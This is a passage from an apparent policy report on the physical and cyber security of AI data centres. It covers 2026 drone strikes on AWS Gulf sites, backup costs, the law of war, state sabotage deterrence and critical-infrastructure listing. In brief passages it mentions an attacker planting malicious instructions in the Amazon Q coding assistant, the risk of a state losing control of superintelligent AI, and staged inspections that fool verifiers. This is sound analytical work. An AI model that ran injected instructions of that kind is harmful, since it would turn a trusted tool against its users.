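Three large banks reported outages, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem. EnterpriseAM, a business news site and AWS customer, moved to another region and restored missing data by hand from its own machines. It reported that Careem and several others had also recovered, but that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact centre were still down.

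Government agencies, banks and healthcare providers are often legally required to keep their data inside the country, so some customers could not move and had to wait for the local sites to recover. RUSI's analysts see this as a challenge to the idea that keeping data at home makes a country safer. They point to Estonia's "data embassy", a store of state data in Luxembourg that remains under Estonian control.

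| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Two UAE zones and one Bahrain zone failed |
| April | A second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline |
| April 30 | AWS said recovery in the UAE would take several more months |
| September 15 | AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one UAE zone |

At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, AWS announced that customer data in Bahrain was beyond recovery, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Work continues on the other two UAE zones, and AWS plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand,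 according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

AWS said that it had lost the data and resources that existed nowhere else and was replacing the damaged infrastructure, a narrower claim than some headlines, which said it could not restart the sites. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had already re-established themselves in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach.

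### Where Iran's account and Amazon's differ

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said AWS supported the American military. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency called the attack on the Bahrain site deliberate and said it was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in enemy military and intelligence work. AWS says the drone in Bahrain landed close to its facility, not on it. Iran may have aimed at the site and missed, or may have claimed a stray hit afterwards.

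AWS declined to comment on the supposed military role. The US military uses AWS, including for what *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes as the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. Neither the military nor AWS has said whether any of that work ran in the Gulf. Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft's facilities, but Microsoft denied any hits or outages, so Iran's claims need some caution.

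RUSI's analysts think Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose, because Shahed drones can easily hit a target that large. They also think Iran very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used those sites. They suggest three motives: to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, to disrupt or learn about military systems, and to bring the war into ordinary people's lives. The evidence is better for the first and third, because banks and delivery apps failed publicly, whereas an army that lost computing capacity would probably not announce it.

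### What Amazon lost, and what its customers lost

AWS suspended billing in both regions during repairs, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* cites a Forbes estimate that customer credits cost the company about $150 million. That equals about eight hours of AWS revenue at its annual rate of $169 billion.

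The $150 million excludes the buildings and machines. DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) puts construction at around $12 million per megawatt before equipment. At that price, replacing a 25 MW building would cost $300 million, and the computers would add to that. Amazon's full loss is therefore probably well above $150 million.

Insurance did not cover the damage, according to Moneywise. Tom Harper, a data centre specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher, said that a typical policy excludes war. Insurers can pay for fires because few clients have one in the same year, but a war can destroy so many clients' property in a week that the premiums from the rest would not cover the claims.

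Amazon could afford the loss. Abuwasel (2026) noted in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that Amazon's share price rose by about 3 per cent after the attack, and analysts expected companies to start paying for backup in a second region. A small firm whose only records were in Bahrain had no such gain to offset its loss. Abuwasel adds that many affected businesses had hardly any presence in the Middle East and did not know their work ran there. A provider that profits from selling extra backup has a weak incentive to include it in the basic service.

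### Spare capacity and what it costs

Suppose an essential AI service needs 10 MW of capacity. At the $41 million per megawatt used earlier, one site would cost $410 million, of which $130 million is for the building, power and cooling. The second row of the table assumes that power and cooling equipment accounts for half of that $130 million. The last row assumes a two-terabyte model and a storage price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month.

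| Arrangement | Cost | What it survives | What still stops the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site without spares | $410 million | Very little | Failure of a major component |
| One site with a spare for every five power and cooling units | $423 million | A broken generator or chiller | Loss of the building |
| Three zones in one region, any two of which can carry the load | $615 million | Loss of one building | Loss of two buildings, or a regional blackout |
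| Two complete sites in distant regions | $820 million | War, flood or blackout in one region | An attack on both, or a fault in shared software |
| One site, with a copy of the model abroad | $410 million, plus $46 a month | Loss of the model | Loss of the building, until the operator finds free chips |

The American Security Project says that full fault tolerance requires complete duplication, which engineers call 2N, of power, cooling and AI hardware. Building both copies on one campus costs about as much as building them at two distant sites, but a single attack on that campus can destroy both.

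Storing a copy of a model abroad costs so little that there is little excuse for losing the model. Finding somewhere to run the copy is harder. The American Security Project reports that only about 1 per cent of data centre space is available. If that rate applied to all 57 GW installed in the United States, about 0.6 GW would be free, which is too little to replace a single one-gigawatt campus, and much of that space probably has no chips.

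Spare chips, like those in a national compute reserve, can be used for research or training until an emergency. This reduces the cost of keeping them to the cost of the interrupted work, but only if there is an agreement in advance about whose work will stop.

### Power and water

An attacker could disrupt a data centre without reaching the computers, because cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines usually stand outside the halls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers could take a site fully offline. According to the American Security Project, protesters and anti-AI groups in the United States have already thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment.

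Backup generators can carry a small site through a long blackout more easily than a large one. A diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt campus would need about 1.7 million gallons a day, or nearly 190 tanker loads. A campus with its own gas plant avoids that problem but depends on a pipeline. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, compromised around 200 American infrastructure organisations, and the American Security Project counts thirteen gas pipeline operators among them. The group also spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and drinking water.

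A medium-sized data centre uses about 110 million gallons of cooling water a year, and a large one can use up to 5 million gallons a day. Much of this water comes from small public utilities, which often have few IT staff and outdated control systems. In November 2023, Iranian hackers took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced staff to run the system by hand. A similar attack could shut down a data centre even if its own defences were excellent, although a closed cooling system or a reserve tank would reduce the danger.

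Data centres can also endanger the grid. Someone who controlled a site's computing schedule could make its demand jump or fall by more than 100 MW at once, and large sites have already disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern US and Texas grids. In August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over the security of the US high-voltage power system (Regan, *Powering the Future*, 2026).

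### A $500 billion estimate and its basis

The American Security Project says the United States needs at least $500 billion of extra investment in "AI compute generation" by 2030, and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences. It shows no calculation for either figure, citing only an article by the consultancy Bain for the first and a guide to data centre costs by the property adviser Encor Advisors for the second. Bain's article estimated that meeting the demand for AI would take about $500 billion of capital investment a year, not an extra $500 billion over several years to make the system more resilient.

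The sums also look small for their purpose. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion would buy about 12 GW, a fifth of the country's current capacity. The $2 billion for defences would buy about two batteries of Patriot air-defence missiles. Spread across existing capacity, it comes to $35 million per gigawatt, less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of building a new gigawatt.

The report is more convincing about the shortage of spare capacity than about what that capacity would cost. Building more data centres would not by itself create a reserve, because companies would sell the new capacity to customers. Someone has to pay to keep part of it available for emergencies. The report also recommends that the government treat AI data centres as a separate critical infrastructure sector.

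### Essential services that depend on AI

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on December 3, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming essential to running electricity grids, transport and communications. AI in turn needs electricity, water and communications, so a failure on either side can spread to the other. If a grid operator relied on software in a data centre on the same grid to restore power, a blackout could disable that software.

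They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. AI may make the dependence harder to reverse, because as it replaces workers, fewer people remain who could step in or do the job by hand. A spare data centre helps with only part of this danger, because a faulty model would make the same mistakes at the second site.

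Pendleton and colleagues want protective measures now, before changes become too expensive or impractical. These measures cost less while an operator is still designing its systems, but their urgency depends on how the AI is used. A water company can manage for a month without AI that drafts its reports, but if AI controls its pumps, it needs staff who can take over at once or a small model on its own premises.

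### When the law of war allows an attack

The usual legal test comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. An attacker may target an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Iran and the United States have not ratified the treaty, but most states regard this test as binding on everyone. Under the test, even a commercially owned data centre can be a lawful target if it helps an army choose targets, but not if it only processes bank payments.

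Many data centres serve both military and civilian clients, and RUSI's analysts stress how hard it is for an attacker to tell which ones do military work. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients, and a client's work can move between regions. That mobility also weakens the military case for an attack, because destroying one building brings little advantage if an army can shift its work elsewhere within minutes, even if it used the building heavily the day before.

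Even when a site qualifies as a military target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. RUSI's analysts state the rule more strictly, saying the advantage must exceed the harm. Deaths in a hospital that loses its systems would weigh heavily in that assessment. Lawyers disagree about whether destroying civilian data counts as damage to an object, so it is unclear whether the permanent data losses in Bahrain would count.

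An attacker also has to do everything feasible to check a target before striking it. If Iran attacked to find out what the data centres were for, as Fars said, it had probably not met that duty. The United Nations Charter separately governs whether Iran was entitled to use force in the UAE or Bahrain at all.

The treaty also calls on defenders to keep military targets away from civilians where feasible. Separate military data centres would protect the banks and delivery apps that now share buildings with defence work. But an enemy could identify separate sites as targets more easily, and the military would lose some of the resilience that makes the commercial cloud attractive.

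### Sabotage as deterrence

The strikes in the Gulf were part of a war that had already begun. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states might also attack data centres to stop a rival from winning the AI race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks and his colleagues consider a state that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. If the project succeeds, the state might dominate all others. If it loses control of the AI, everyone may suffer. Either outcome threatens its rivals, so they have a strong reason to intervene. They could begin with spying and covert interference with training, then move to cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data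 centres. Large sites are conspicuous and hard to defend, so each state should expect its own bid for dominance to fail, and hold back. The researchers call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. To make this deterrence more stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and allow more inspection.

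The events of March 2026 support the premise that cheap weapons can disable data centres. They are much weaker evidence of whether a state would bomb such a site in the United States or China, which, unlike Bahrain and the UAE, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Rivals may also struggle to know when to act. A one-gigawatt campus may need only days for a frontier training run, and bombing it will not destroy weights the developer has already copied abroad. If better algorithms now matter more than the size of a data centre, the decisive work might happen at a site too small to attract attention. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states could not reliably observe how far a rival had progressed or be confident that sabotage would succeed.

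The comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness. A nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks, because enough of its weapons would survive for it to retaliate. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a nervous government has reason to strike early, perhaps on a false alarm. The rival, in turn, has reason to hide, scatter or bury its computers. The UAE is already considering underground data centres, though for protection against drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A buried hall would still need power and a way to release heat at the surface.

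Sabotage could deter a government even if it did not succeed every time. A government that expected a one-in-three chance of losing a $41 billion campus might prefer to negotiate, and covert interference carries less risk of war than bombing. But this deterrent works only while data centres remain vulnerable. Distant backups that keep hospitals running also make a dangerous project harder to stop, unless rivals can tell which facilities serve which purpose.

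### Who should pay for defence and war risk

Amazon is unlikely to recover its losses from Iran. Abuwasel cites a case arising from the Spanish-American War of 1898. The US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables because Spain used them, and in 1923 an international tribunal ruled that the United States owed the company nothing. The company's contracts required it to carry Spanish official messages, which tied it closely to Spain's war effort. A cloud company with military customers would have a similar problem recovering its losses.

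Whether the provider or the customer bears the loss depends on their contract. In 2017, courts in Dubai ruled against an aviation company that had cancelled a charter flight when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. They held that anyone who signs a contract during a regional war should expect military disruption. Abuwasel concludes that cloud providers will have to refund their customers and absorb their own costs. That conclusion is less certain for contracts signed before the fighting with Iran began. A refund would also be worth far less than a company's lost records.

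The clear advantage of leaving the risk with the owner is that the owner chooses the location, the roof's thickness and the distance to the backup site. But as with theft, the owner will spend too little on protection if most of the harm falls on others. Customers can protect themselves by keeping copies abroad, if they know where their data is and the law lets them move it.

Companies can buy separate war-risk insurance, but it is complex and insurers often dispute claims. One of the Carnegie scenarios for the Gulf described earlier assumed that insurance would cost 0.5 per cent of the investment a year, or about $205 million for a $41 billion campus. Even without the insurer's own costs, that premium would cover expected losses only if the chance of total loss were below one in 200 a year. Few insurers would accept that rate in a region where drones hit two of AWS's three UAE zones in one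 morning.

A government can cover losses too large for private insurers, as the United Kingdom does for terrorism through a scheme called Pool Re. Companies can still see from their premiums which places are dangerous. If the premium were the same everywhere, taxpayers would be subsidising the riskiest sites.

The host state is the natural provider of air defence, because it controls the airspace and collects the taxes. RUSI's analysts ask whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres, and what the companies would owe in return. Defence is expensive, since a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and the drone it might shoot down costs roughly $30,000. Cheaper guns and interceptor drones help, but any battery assigned to a foreign company's campus is unavailable to protect a city or a desalination plant. A host could reasonably charge the owner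 for protection beyond what it gives ordinary factories and offices.

The American Security Project points out that the United States has no legal framework setting out what it owes to American-owned AI sites abroad. A general promise to defend them would encourage companies to build in dangerous places and leave taxpayers to pay for the protection. The US government has a stronger reason to pay where its military uses a site, because that use can make a civilian building a lawful target. The Pentagon could pay for the extra protection and backup its work requires, or move that work to its own sites.

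## Critical infrastructure status and security rules

Critical infrastructure means assets whose failure would gravely harm a country and which its government formally lists as critical. A 2001 US law defines it as systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The US list has 16 sectors, including energy, water, health care and banking, but data centres do not have their own sector.

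When the United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, operators gained a dedicated team of officials, priority access to the security agencies and a place in emergency planning. The designation itself imposed no new legal duties; those required a separate law.

### What listing does

In the United States, each critical infrastructure sector has a lead agency that works with companies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to assess and reduce risks to the sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) explains that companies can also get threat intelligence, security software and help after an attack, often for free. Agencies consider critical infrastructure status when they decide where to spend limited resources.

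Having a lead agency does not guarantee that a sector is well protected. The existing lead agencies had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors, but GAO, Congress's auditor, found gaps in the guidance Homeland Security had given them, including on how to identify risks and judge their size.

Listing a sector as critical infrastructure does not by itself oblige companies to do anything. Electricity and water are both listed, but the electricity industry has binding cybersecurity standards and the water industry has nothing comparable. Congress provided for the electricity standards in 2005, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and the water industry sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction in October, about six weeks before Iranian hackers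 took over the controller in Aliquippa.

The closest thing to a legal duty that comes with being on the list of critical infrastructure sectors is in CIRCIA, a 2022 incident-reporting law. Once CISA's rule under that law takes effect, covered companies in listed sectors will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Listing does not bring public money, air defence or a grid connection, and does not override a county's moratorium.

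### Listing the buildings or the whole industry

A government could list data centres alone as critical infrastructure, or the whole AI sector. A data centre listing would cover the advertising campus and the frontier model campus compared earlier, along with sites that only store files. It would leave out a developer's offices, where an employee might copy research secrets, and the software through which customers use a model. An AI sector listing could include those offices and that software, as well as chip designers and chip factories.

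*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a proposal from the Washington non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an attack that listing data centres as critical infrastructure would not have covered. In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. Better walls and generators would have made no difference. They would matter a great deal in a drone strike, but about as much for a data centre with ordinary servers as for one with AI chips.

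CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, prefers a narrower approach. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reported that he regards AI as a capability that depends on infrastructure. He told a conference that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", and gave data centres and communications networks as examples. CISA is shifting its focus from whole sectors to the systems whose loss would do the most harm. That would let it concentrate on a campus that runs hospital services rather than one that ranks advertisements. But officials would have to know which services each site runs, and an operator can move work between sites within hours.

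### Who is responsible in Washington

The American critical infrastructure system already partly covers data centres. In testimony to Congress in April, the retired admiral Montgomery (2026) treated them as part of the communications and information technology sectors, so a hyperscaler can probably get CISA's help as a technology company. But several agencies share responsibility for data centres, and according to the American Security Project, none has the job of studying the new risks to them or leading the national response to an attack on one.

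| Body | Its part in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models have hacking abilities that need special handling |
| CISA | Directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies and helps infrastructure operators |
| Pentagon, Energy Department, intelligence agencies | Offer to help AI companies with security, including at data centres |
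| Commerce Department | Controls chip exports and houses the government's AI standards centre |

Much of this division comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the order followed months of reported debate inside the administration over how to weigh new models' hacking abilities against other aims. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Developers may choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out using this arrangement to create compulsory licensing. S&P Global (2026) reported that the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, followed on July 14.

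The order does not mention data centres, but NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from the same month, does. It directs agencies to protect frontier models and the sites that run them from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until about early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partners would share threat intelligence, test defences together, help vet staff and improve the security of data centres, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The partnerships give companies much of what listing would bring, but place no obligations on those that decline to join.

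The administration has kept to this approach. When it announced another executive order and an accord with the industry on September 29, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the President's AI task force has discussed how to get critical sectors to report cyberattacks that use AI, according to Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026).

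CISA would be an obvious lead agency, but it is weaker than it was. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that it has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, though it plans to hire more than 300 people. In November, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) found CISA missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force, and experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Late that month, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) promised a coordinated effort across agencies.

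The legal basis for cooperation is also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports that in 2025 the administration abolished the framework that let companies and officials discuss infrastructure in confidence. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, which began in July 2026, lets CISA call companies together quickly and add individual firms to existing sectors. CISA could therefore bring in an AI developer without creating a new sector. But the law that supports sharing cyber threat information was due to expire in December, and a new sector would achieve little if companies risked a lawsuit whenever they shared a warning.

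### The proposal to list AI

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the President to designate the whole AI sector, from model developers to chip factories, as critical infrastructure. Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal with Terrence Kelly, told Johnson that CISA should lead because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries. The lead agency would identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage and work with industry on security standards. The most forceful step would need Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force, which would audit the physical, cyber and staff security of data centres and develop enforceable rules.

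To qualify as a new sector under CISA's test, an industry must form a coherent whole, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and coordination must help. The second condition is the hardest to meet. The proposal cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week, but people who use a tool every day may still be able to manage without it for a month. The military evidence is stronger, because American forces have used AI for targeting in the war with Iran, and a failure during an operation could kill people.

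In 2024 the Biden administration declined to list space systems or the bioeconomy as critical infrastructure sectors. Officials thought space systems were already too deeply embedded in other sectors and the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Kelly and Maksimov reply that space already had regulators, while AI has threats of its own, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights. This answers the objection about the bioeconomy better than the one about space. They argue for listing AI largely because every other sector depends on it, which is close to the reason officials gave for refusing space.

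Some opponents object to the bureaucracy. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, accepts that AI may create risks worth regulating but calls the present system for critical infrastructure "simply unfit for any AI regulatory task". Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects a fight over which agency would lead, since Commerce and Treasury have both become prominent in AI policy. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official who co-wrote Carnegie's *Load-Bearing*, expects developers and data centre operators to be listed eventually, but told Johnson that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. These are good reasons to choose the lead agency and its powers before announcing a new sector, but they do not justify leaving responsibilities split among five or more agencies, as they are now.

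Listing could also strengthen lenders' belief that the government would rescue a failing AI company, with the moral hazard described earlier. Health care and transport are both listed sectors, but the federal government did not rescue Hahnemann University Hospital in Philadelphia, which closed in 2019, while it gave airlines tens of billions of dollars in 2020. Officials seem to care more about how many companies are failing at once, and who could replace them, than about whether a sector is listed. A listing could state that the government will protect the service but let shareholders take their losses.

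Established companies may gain more than newcomers. They can spread the cost of compliance over more customers, and they are more likely to take part when officials write the standards. Kelly and Maksimov's plan to single out the most important companies would partly offset this advantage by putting the heaviest duties on the largest firms. But those firms would also get priority for intelligence and help. Small developers would need basic threat warnings even if exempt from the stricter duties.

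Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI industry groups have spent months seeking to have AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens, and that lobbyists want the critical infrastructure listing partly for this reason. Companies have a legitimate need to share warnings, since people have thrown explosives at data centre equipment. But many residents oppose data centres peacefully, and a company could easily describe an organised campaign against a site as a threat to it. A listing should therefore limit the exchange to information about violence, sabotage and intrusion. This concern applies much less to a lead agency or a security standard, neither of which requires files on protesters.

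### The standard that the government promised

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration promised technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department's standards institute were to write them with industry. The commitment is in the plan's section on data centres for military and intelligence use, so it does not cover every commercial data centre.

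No finished version appears to be public as of early December 2026. In June, NSPM-11 still called for a roadmap that would include commissioning high-security computing facilities, and in August Americans for Responsible Innovation was still urging a basic security standard for AI data centres. The agencies may have written a classified version. That would help government contractors, but a developer designing a commercial campus could not follow it, and a lender could not put it in a contract. The most detailed public document is still the SL5 draft, which is not binding.

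### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom has gone further than the United States by adding legal duties to data centres' critical infrastructure status. The government put its Cyber Security and Resilience legislation before Parliament in November 2025. The legislation covers data centres with at least 1 MW of computing load, or 10 MW if the owner uses the site only for its own work. The communications regulator Ofcom is to supervise them day to day, and operators must warn customers likely to be affected by an incident. The duties apply only once ministers bring them into force.

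The European Union regulates data centre companies through its NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law that member states had to put into national law by October 17, 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states for missing the deadline.

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Sites of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW if used only by their owner | Data centre service providers with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million |
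| Main duty | Appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks | The same |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, with a final report a month later |
| Highest ordinary fine | £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is more | €10 million or 2 per cent for the most important entities, €7 million or 1.4 per cent for others, whichever is more |

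Britain's 1 MW threshold is low for an AI site, since 1 MW powers about seven of the Nvidia racks described earlier. But a developer could keep the weights of its best model in a private 8 MW site, which would fall below the 10 MW threshold for private sites.

The EU has a wider gap of this kind, because a company that runs a data centre only for its own purposes does not count as a data centre service provider. A hyperscaler would still have duties as a cloud company, but a developer that trained models in its own data centre and sold no cloud services might have no duties.

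Neither law sets a security level or mentions model weights. A regulator could decide that "appropriate" protection for a frontier model means resisting foreign intelligence services, or it could accept the ordinary good practice of a bank. Both laws cover more than hacking. NIS2 also requires protection against physical dangers such as fire, theft and power failure, so the EU exempts digital infrastructure from most of the duties in its separate directive on physical resilience.

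### Special compute zones

A government can also offer companies benefits in return for better security. In February 2025, Arnab Datta and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, the think tank that later called for a sprint to SL5, proposed "special compute zones" for AI clusters of at least 5 GW. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, developers and computing firms would have to invest in protecting their technology from foreign states. The zones could use federal land, old coal sites or places with nuclear or geothermal power, and would eventually hold tens to hundreds of gigawatts.

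The proposal addresses the competition problem described in the discussion of theft, because a company that gets power a year earlier may come out ahead of its rivals even after paying for strong security. Carnegie estimates that a year's delay costs a 100 MW American site $543 million, which would be about $5.4 billion for a gigawatt. Spread over the twelve years in Carnegie's model at its 6 per cent discount rate, that is about $650 million a year. An operator should therefore be willing to pay up to that much a year for security in order to open a year sooner.

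The government can make this trade only if it withholds the same help from companies that refuse. In January 2025, a Biden administration order opened federal land to AI data centres and attached some security requirements. Datta and Fist considered these too weak and objected that the order's clean-energy condition ruled out gas. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, which speeds up permits for data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The new order set no comparable security conditions. Companies can now get much of the speed-up without meeting such conditions, so a zone would have to offer something more, such as scarce turbines or cheaper finance.

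Once a campus has its permit and its power plant, the operator also has less reason to keep paying for guards and restricted networks. This reverses the obsolescing bargain described earlier, because the company has already received what it wanted. The government would need to release its help in stages or be able to reclaim it. Zones do not improve security at sites built elsewhere, and they are much more useful for new campuses than for the 57 GW already installed.

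### Four levers on one campus

The present administration relies mainly on cybersecurity, infrastructure and purchasing policy, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. If a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion operated a one-gigawatt campus, protecting it against foreign states might cost $600 million a year. In this example, the protection would prevent losses from theft and sabotage averaging $200 million a year for the company and $1 billion for everyone else. Society would benefit overall, but the company would be $400 million a year worse off, and each policy has to make up that difference.

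| Lever | What it is worth to the operator | When it covers the $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory rule | A fine of up to $800 million at the British rate, or $400 million at the EU's | If the yearly chance of the full fine is at least 50 per cent, or 100 per cent in the EU |
| Condition on public help | About $650 million a year for opening one year sooner | If the operator needs the help and could lose it later |
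| Purchasing standard | $50 million a year, on a $200 million contract with a 25 per cent profit | If such contracts reach $1.6 billion a year |
| Liability | Up to $1 billion a year less in expected damages | If courts make it pay at least 40 per cent of the public's losses |

Only mandatory rules reach every operator above the threshold, including those that want nothing from the government. But regulators rarely impose the largest fine, and they can punish only the failures they discover. EU authorities can also seek to have the chief executive of a non-compliant essential company temporarily barred from management, which may frighten executives more than a fine that shareholders pay. Because the rules have to suit many kinds of site, they will probably set a minimum well below SL5.

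Governments can demand more when they attach conditions to public help, because the company receives something valuable in return. For this campus, a year's head start is worth more than the $600 million security bill. But a developer that has private land and its own gas turbines, and needs no federal permits, can refuse the conditions.

Purchasing standards protect the buyer's own data well but do little for the rest of the campus. The operator could build one secure hall for government work. If costs rose in proportion to size, a 50 MW hall would need $30 million of extra security a year, which the contract's $50 million profit would cover. The developer's best unreleased model might still be in the next hall under ordinary protection. Companies also need to trust that officials will apply the standard fairly. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that in August 2026 a federal court ruled that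 the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and found that it had retaliated against the company for insisting on limits to how its models could be used. Published technical criteria would make such misuse harder.

Liability would in principle make operators account for the harm that a model theft does to others, but a theft may go unnoticed for years, victims may be unable to prove which stolen model harmed them, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Insurers could inspect sites and charge careless operators more, as they do for fire. They are least useful against the most capable attackers, because Lloyd's of London has required its market's standalone cyber policies to exclude severe state-backed attacks since 2023. Liability therefore works better for losses caused by criminals or carelessness than for those caused by foreign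 states.

For this campus, the best approach is probably to set a mandatory minimum and make stricter protection a condition of federal land, power or finance. The minimum would keep a rival from saving money by neglecting basic security, and public help would pay for measures that no company would buy alone. The government would have to attach the condition before construction starts, while the operator still needs its help.

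## Inspection and verification of large computing sites

Security stops outsiders from stealing, altering or destroying what is inside a data centre, while oversight means checking what the operator does there. The operator of a well-guarded site could still train a model that the law forbids or rent chips to a customer that export rules exclude. Good security can also make oversight harder, because walls and closed networks keep out inspectors as well as spies.

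### From the operator's word to outside evidence

Governments can check on an operator in four ways, each relying less on the operator's own statements than the one before. In reporting, the operator states what it owns and does. In an audit, an outsider examines its records and questions its staff. In an inspection, outsiders visit the site and look at the machines. Verification tests the operator's statements against evidence it cannot easily fake, such as readings from a meter the inspector owns.

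| Step | Where the evidence comes from | How a dishonest operator could still deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The operator | By lying |
| Audit | The operator's records | By keeping false records |
| Inspection | The machines, on the day of the visit | By staging the visit |
| Verification | Tests and instruments the inspector controls | By disguising the work or corrupting the test |

Staged visits can deceive inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment accusing three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers to stand in for machines already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

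An outsider's independence also depends on who hires them. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early December the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The audits cover the safety of models, so they may not include counting chips.

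### A scheme in stages, and the law today

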